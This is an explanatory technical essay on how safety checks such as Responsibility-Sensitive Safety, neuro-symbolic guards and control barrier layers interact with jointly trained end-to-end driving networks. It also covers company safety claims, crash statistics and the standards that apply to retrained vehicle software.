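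Modular stacks also lose information between modules. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that perception modules often optimise detection scores that have little to do with planning. End-to-end systems avoid this by training every part for driving. Early ones turned a camera image directly into a steering angle, but many recent ones compute detected objects, maps or planned waypoints as intermediate outputs. Engineers can read these values, but training on the final output can change what they mean, as it did when the distance network learned to add 2 m.

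| Design | Where the explicit part sits | What joint training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Modular stack | Often in planning and control | Nothing, if engineers train each module alone |
| End-to-end network | Nowhere that the output has to pass through | Everything |
| End-to-end network with a separate check | After the network, on its command or path | The proposals, and any perception the check shares with the network |
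| Network trained through a vehicle model or barrier layer | Inside the network | The layer's inputs, and any trainable parameters in it |

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye's RSS, whose safe distance is a more general form of the braking rule, can serve as the separate check. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start by ruling out a guarantee that a car will never be in an accident. A car on a busy motorway, with others on all sides, can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. They try to prove instead that the car never causes an accident. Their definition of cause follows the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. RSS has five rules:

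- do not hit the car in front;
- do not cut in recklessly;
- do not insist on the right of way if another driver has not given it;
- be careful where visibility is limited;
- avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes an RSS rule as a condition on the traffic situation together with a "proper response" that preserves it. For a car following another, the condition is a minimum distance:

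$$d_{\min} = \left[\,v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}\,\right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most $a$ during that time and then brakes by at least $b$, while the front car never brakes harder than $B$. The brackets replace a negative result with zero. If both cars drive at 20 m/s, with $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a = 2$, $b = 8$ and $B = 10$ m/s², the distance is $10 + 0.25 + 27.6 - 20 = 17.8$ m.

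When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must brake at $b$ or more after the response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that this prevents rear-end collisions. Each dangerous episode starts from a safe distance and ends, without a collision, when the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. With several cars nearby, the car calculates the acceleration limit for each one and obeys the lowest. The proof does not depend on how the car otherwise chooses its actions, so it still holds after engineers retrain a neural planner, provided the proper response overrides the planner.

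The proof depends on $B$, the assumed limit on the front car's braking. If that car brakes at 12 m/s² instead of the assumed 10, the rear car follows the rule and still hits it at 7.3 m/s. A larger $B$ protects against this but increases the required gap. With no limit on $B$, the gap is 37.8 m, because the rear car must treat any vehicle ahead as already stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent normal traffic, and they want regulators to set the values. Engineers should not let a training loss set them. A loss that rewards progress would lower $B$, since near $B = 10$ each reduction of 1 m/s² shortens the required gap by about 2 m.

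Road conditions cause a similar difficulty. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that RSS needs information about both vehicles, the shape of the road and the driving conditions, all of which vary and are uncertain. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 2 m/s² while the front car still has grip, the required distance rises from 17.8 to 100.5 m. A car that always assumed ice would be safer but could hardly drive in traffic. If a network estimates the grip instead, the proof depends on one more learned quantity.

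The safe-distance proof also takes the positions and speeds of other vehicles as given, as does the KeYmaera X proof for a highway car. RSS therefore cannot check the distance to a pedestrian whom every sensor misses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately, with redundant sensors and statistical validation.

### A guard on a frozen driving network

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tests a separate check in simulation. The check is attached to TransFuser v6 (TFv6), a network that learned to drive by imitation and combines camera, lidar and radar data. All of TFv6's weights stay frozen, so this is static integration.

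The guard represents a command as two numbers. The first, $u$, runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle), and the second, $s$, is the steering. Four rules set upper limits on $u$, for obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights and pedestrians. A fifth limits the steering at high speed to keep the tyres from losing grip. For a red light at distance $d$, less a buffer, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car can still stop and compares it with the actual speed $v$:

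$$v_{\text{stop}} = \sqrt{2\,a_{\text{brake}}\,d}, \qquad u \le \frac{v_{\text{stop}} - v}{v_{\text{comfort}}}$$

If, for example, $a_{\text{brake}}$ is 4 m/s², $d$ is 12.5 m and $v_{\text{comfort}}$ is 4 m/s, the safe speed is 10 m/s. A car travelling at 12 m/s must apply at least half its braking, while one at 9 m/s may use up to a quarter of its throttle. The guard loosens the limit in proportion to the network's uncertainty about whether the light is red.

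The more elaborate obstacle rule draws a corridor around TFv6's planned waypoints and ignores objects outside it, so the car does not brake for vehicles parked at the kerb. Inside the corridor, the rule combines camera detections with radar speeds and reacts to solid objects that only the radar detects, such as an animal that the network has not learned to recognise. It then applies a stopping distance similar to the one in RSS.

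The guard projects the proposed command onto the set that all five rules allow. Each rule limits only one of the command's two numbers, so the guard can correct each number separately. The corrected command therefore obeys the calculated limits whatever the network proposes.

Showing that the car stops in time requires a further argument. At exactly the safe speed, the red-light formula forbids throttle but requires no braking, so a moment later the car is going too fast. Suppose the car in the example starts at 10 m/s, its brakes deliver up to 8 m/s² and its braking is proportional to $u$. If it brakes only as hard as the formula requires, it is still moving at about 4 m/s when $d$ reaches zero and stops about 2 m further on, so the buffer must be at least that long. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues call the corrections safe by construction if the hazard is perceived correctly, but they do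 not prove that the car stays safe from one time step to the next.

The evaluation used Fail2Drive, a benchmark of 100 pairs of short routes in the driving simulator CARLA. Both routes in a pair present the same hazard on the same road, but one uses familiar objects and the other changes their appearance and arrangement. Each route was run three times.

| Measure | Familiar, TFv6 alone | Familiar, with guard | Unfamiliar, TFv6 alone | Unfamiliar, with guard |
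|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (routes completed cleanly) | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score (progress, less penalties) | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Harmonic mean of the two | 91.7 | 89.4 | 74.8 | 80.6 |

Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3 to 3.0 per cent of routes, with fixed objects from 15.0 to 7.7 per cent, and with vehicles from 4.7 to 3.3 per cent. Driving also became slower, with minimum-speed infractions rising from 72.3 to 92.0 per cent and timeouts rising by 5 to 8 percentage points. The driving score barely changed because it penalises delays as well as collisions. On Bench2Drive, another benchmark with situations familiar to TFv6, the guard lowered the success rate from 99.0 to 94.8 per cent.

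The improvement on unfamiliar routes is large enough to take seriously, but some of the collision figures are based on few events. If they refer to the 300 unfamiliar runs, pedestrian collisions fell from 19 to 9 and vehicle collisions from 14 to 10, and the difference in vehicle collisions could easily be chance. The figures for TFv6 without the guard come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, not from runs made alongside the guarded ones.

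Better perception might help more than better rules. PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner that reads the true positions of objects from the simulator, completed 95.3 per cent of the unfamiliar routes cleanly. Perception does not explain the whole difference, because PDM-Lite also plans its own path, while the guard can only restrict TFv6's commands. When TFv6 planned a path into the oncoming lane, the guard stopped the car until time ran out. The benchmark records this as a timeout, but on a real road, stopping in front of oncoming traffic could cause a crash.

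Fine-tuning TFv6 with the guard attached would create a new risk. The obstacle rule narrows the corridor it checks when the planned waypoints curve around an object, so that the guard does not block an evasive manoeuvre. A network trained to make fast progress could learn to output curved waypoints whenever the guard was about to brake. The obstacle rule would then check fewer obstacles, even though all five rules were unchanged.

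### Barrier layers with a camera

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained perception and a safety filter together in *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. A network takes a camera image and estimates the car's position in its lane, its heading, and the distance and sideways position of an obstacle. It also outputs a proposed command and the barrier penalties. A BarrierNet layer computes the final command from these outputs, and gradients pass back through the layer during training.

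The training data came from about two hours of real driving, which a simulator expanded to some 400,000 images. A conventional controller with access to the true positions supplied the correct commands. The loss also penalised errors in the estimated positions. This makes the network less likely to change what the estimates represent, but it does not bound their errors.

| System, in simulation | Crash rate | Average closest distance to the obstacle |
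|---|---|---|
| Without the barrier layer | 53% | 0.43 m |
| With the barrier layer | 28% | 0.55 m |
| With the barrier layer and the true obstacle position | 3% | 0.61 m |

The layer prevented almost half of the crashes, and giving it the true obstacle position prevented most of the rest. The theorem about the barrier condition can be correct in both cases, but it applies to the simulated road only when the positions are right. Crashes became much more common as the error in the obstacle's sideways position grew, because a large error can place the obstacle on the wrong side of the car, and the layer may then steer towards it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the remaining 3 per cent came from differences between the equations of motion and the simulated car, and from motion between time steps.

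They also relaxed the limits on the car's commands during training, because the optimisation problem could otherwise have no solution. They restored the limits for use, but acknowledge that an unfamiliar image could still leave the filter with no permitted command, and propose a further constraint to prevent this.

They then drove a Lexus on a snowy test site, mostly with virtual obstacles added to the camera images. The layer gave the car more room around obstacles and corrected at least one approach that would otherwise have failed. These tests show the system can run on a real car, but there were too few to estimate how often it would crash.

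Xu, Che and Alrifaee (2025), in *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, kept the filter separate and gave it the road boundaries from a map. They deliberately used a badly trained planner, which hit the boundaries an average of 7 to 29 times per 30-second run, depending on the road. With the filter, the planner had no collisions in 20 runs. This result does not depend on camera estimates, but it covers only the road boundaries. The filter does not account for other vehicles, and it can fail to find a solution when the road suddenly narrows.

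The simulated vehicle was also 16 cm long and could brake at 40 m/s², five times as hard as the car in the braking example, so a permitted command was easier to find. The theorem's condition includes a small margin that depends on the time step, but Xu and colleagues treated it as zero in the experiments. The collision-free runs are good evidence that the filter works, but they do not show that the proof covers the program used in the experiments.

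### A logic solver and a vehicle model

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (Wei and AbdAlmageed, 2026) puts logic inside the planner. It uses answer set programming, in which a solver finds conclusions consistent with a set of facts and rules. At each moment, a perception network supplies facts such as an object's distance and speed, and a large language model suggests three to six rules. The solver combines these with fixed safety rules and chooses one of nine actions and one of six target speeds, giving emergencies priority over efficiency.

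The solver's decision follows from the facts and rules it receives, and training the planner does not change this. The planner, however, does not have to carry the decision out. It converts the decision into a list of learned numbers, which influence the shape of the path, and into a learned change to the car's starting speed. A kinematic bicycle model, a simple set of equations for how a car moves and turns, then calculates a path. Finally, the network adds a correction:

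$$\tau_{\text{final}} = \tau_{\text{physics}} + \lambda\tanh(\tau_{\text{residual}})$$

The correction bypasses the vehicle model. The $\tanh$ limits its size, but a correction within that limit can still bend the path in a way the model's equations do not allow. An extra penalty in the loss discourages sideways corrections but does not rule them out. The learned speed change can also make the calculated path start at a speed the car does not have.

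In the paper's example, a pedestrian crosses 4.5 m ahead of a car travelling at 6.9 m/s. The solver correctly chooses "yield" with a target speed of zero. The network then lowers the starting speed in the model by about 2 m/s and initially brakes at about 2 m/s². Braking constantly at that rate, the real car would need almost 12 m to stop, and even from the lowered speed it would need 6 m. The car could brake harder later, or the pedestrian could move out of the way, but the solver's decision does not force the car to stop in time.

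Wei and AbdAlmageed evaluated the planner on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The test was open-loop, meaning that they compared planned paths with the recordings without letting the planner drive. Its paths were on average 0.57 m from the human driver's, compared with 0.60 m for an earlier planner called MomAD. They overlapped another object in 0.075 per cent of cases, compared with 0.09 per cent for MomAD and 0.11 per cent for a version of the new planner with the vehicle model but no logic.

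The logic may have helped, but these differences are tiny. The method's collision rate three seconds ahead was 0.17 per cent, against 0.22 for MomAD, or roughly 10 collisions against 13 in a validation set of about 6,000 moments. The paper states that the method "inherently guarantees collision avoidance", but its collision rate contradicts this. The language model also takes about a second per moment, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 20 m, so the researchers prepared all the decisions in advance and suggest updating the rules less often in a real car.

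| System | What holds whatever the network learns | What the tests only measure |
|---|---|---|
| Guard on TFv6 | The command obeys the limits calculated from the perceived scene | Collisions with pedestrians on 3.0% of unfamiliar routes |
| Barrier layer with a camera | The car avoids obstacles if their positions and the equations of motion are right, the filter acts continuously and a permitted command exists | A 28% crash rate, or 3% with true positions |
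| Barrier filter for road edges | The car stays within known boundaries, under similar assumptions | No collisions in 20 simulated runs |
| Answer set planner | The symbolic decision follows from the supplied facts and rules | Overlaps in 0.075% of planned paths |

### What companies publish about their systems

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a jointly trained model that lets gradients pass all the way through and also outputs readable values for objects and road features. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate layer on the car checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop".

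Waymo calls the checking layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. A learned check can catch many errors, but it needs its own proof before it can serve as the explicit component in a guarantee. Neither document gives a theorem about the layer. Waymo also says that the part of the model that generates paths produces signals for validating them. If the check relies on those signals, one perception error could affect both the path and the check.

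General Motors describes a similar combination. Agarwal (2026), in *Compound AI*, argues that modular systems are easier to validate than end-to-end systems but adapt less well to new situations. GM's design trains a shared network with gradients from the planned path. It also decodes readable tracks and maps, and guardrails check each path against physics, drivable space and safety margins. The guardrails can use those tracks and maps, so joint training could change the guardrails' inputs. Agarwal presents the design as a way to strengthen safety assurance but does not state a guarantee.

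NVIDIA says that its DRIVE AV software runs a safety-certified perception and planning stack alongside an end-to-end one. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions independent safety checks on the company's Alpamayo driving model. NVIDIA also says that the testing company TÜV SÜD has certified its development processes. Such a certificate shows that engineers followed an approved procedure, which is useful evidence but not a formal proof of how the car will behave.

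Mobileye comes closest to publishing a formal guarantee. Its *Compound AI* (2025) says that engineers develop perception, planning and actuation independently, and that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) encodes safety principles the system does not have to learn. The RSS theorem is public, and a fixed RSS check would keep its guarantee when the planner is retrained. The theorem covers only driving decisions and depends on assumptions about sensing and other drivers.

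For perception errors, Mobileye has a second theorem, about three systems called Primary, Guardian and Fallback. The Primary might predict where the lane is, and the Guardian judges whether that prediction is valid. If the Guardian rejects it, the car uses the Fallback's prediction. The combination fails only if at least two of the three fail. If each fails with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the others, the probability of a combined failure is

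$$3\epsilon^2 - 2\epsilon^3$$

If each system fails once in a thousand times, the combination fails about three times in a million. It also avoids a drawback of simpler redundancy, since braking whenever any of three sensors triggers it would triple the rate of unnecessary braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"*.

The theorem assumes that the three systems fail independently, which may no longer be true after joint training. Suppose the systems share a network, and one image in 100,000 causes that network to miss the lane, so that all three systems fail. The combined failure rate is then at least ten in a million, more than three times the calculated rate. Each system could still pass its own test with a failure rate of one in a thousand. Engineers would have to test how often the systems fail together, and repeat that test after retraining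 any shared part.

None of these companies describes a formal guarantee for a complete car, from sensors to brakes. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) defines a safety case as a "formal" way to explain how a company decides that its system is safe enough, with evidence such as test methods, metrics and results. A safety case could include a theorem but does not need one.

### Crash statistics

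The companies rely mainly on driving records and simulation. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, says that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Thirumalai has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Waymo's driving record also supports its design.

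Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, reports that Waymo's cars had 82 to 92 per cent fewer crashes than average human drivers in three serious categories, over more than 170 million driverless miles through December 2025. The categories are crashes that set off an airbag, caused an injury, or caused a serious injury or worse.

This evidence covers conditions that the theorems leave out. The cars drove with real cameras and brakes, among people who did not follow RSS, so the figures include any crashes that resulted from perception errors. For judging whether Waymo's cars have injured fewer people than human drivers would have, this evidence is much better than a proof about planning.

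Waymo's comparison provides less evidence about very rare accidents. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that a car would have to drive 30 million miles to test whether it matches human drivers on fatal accidents, and 30 billion miles to test whether it meets their stricter target. Waymo's comparison covers almost six times the first distance but less than a hundredth of the second. At the average speed of 30 miles an hour that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume, it amounts to about 5.7 million hours of driving. A fleet that caused one fatal accident every 10 million hours would be a hundred times worse than the stricter target, but would still have a 57 per cent chance of completing those hours without a fatal accident.

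Retraining makes the safety record harder to apply to the current car. Waymo says it continuously retrains its models on its driving data, so the 170 million miles combine many versions. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives a new version every four weeks. Each version then drives only 16 million miles, about half of what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say is needed to compare its fatal accident rate with that of human drivers. Older miles remain relevant if the versions behave alike, but engineers need other evidence to show that they do.

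A driverless car can also break rules without raising the crash rate. For example, it might enter a lane closed for construction, where workers could have been present, and leave without hitting anything. An explicit rule against entering closed lanes would address this directly, but only if the perception system recognised the closure.

Mobileye also treats crash rates as an insufficient measure of safety. AEE Mobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving* summarises Mobileye's two requirements: a car must be statistically no more dangerous than human drivers, and it must not take unreasonable risks. Mobileye has to disclose where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risks.

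### Safety standards and approval after retraining

The main safety standards call for engineers to reassess a changed system, but they do not require a formal guarantee for its driving decisions. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faulty electronics and software. It requires engineers to analyze how each change affects safety, and it recommends but does not require formal verification of the most safety-critical software units. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, a car can meet this standard and still crash because fault-free software makes a bad decision.

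ISO 21448 covers hazards from functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a neural network that misses pedestrians in camera images at dusk. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, including training data and monitoring after release. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case that the developer keeps up to date as the product changes.

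If engineers retrain the distance network in the car with a 2 m margin in its braking rule, a change analysis should show that the margin depends on the network's error. They would then have to measure the error again and update the safety case if it had grown.

UN Regulation No. 156 adds an outside check on software updates in countries that have adopted it, including European Union members. Before releasing an update, a manufacturer must assess and record whether it affects an approved system, changes the vehicle's functions or affects its safe operation. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority. New network weights can trigger these duties just as new code can, because the duties depend on what the update affects.

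UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, even contains a version of the braking rule. As adopted in 2020, it requires the system to avoid a collision with a car that cuts in ahead if the time to collision is greater than

$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds,}$$

where $v$ is the closing speed in metres per second. The rule also requires the other car to have been visible for a short time beforehand. Multiplying by $v$ turns the time into a distance, $0.35v + v^2/12$, which is the stopping distance for a delay of 0.35 s and braking at 6 m/s². At 20 m/s, it is 40.3 m. The regulation uses the formula as a performance requirement and does not say how the system must meet it, so a network can qualify without containing the rule. Passing the cut-in tests shows that the network met the requirement in the cases tested, and after retraining those results describe the old weights.
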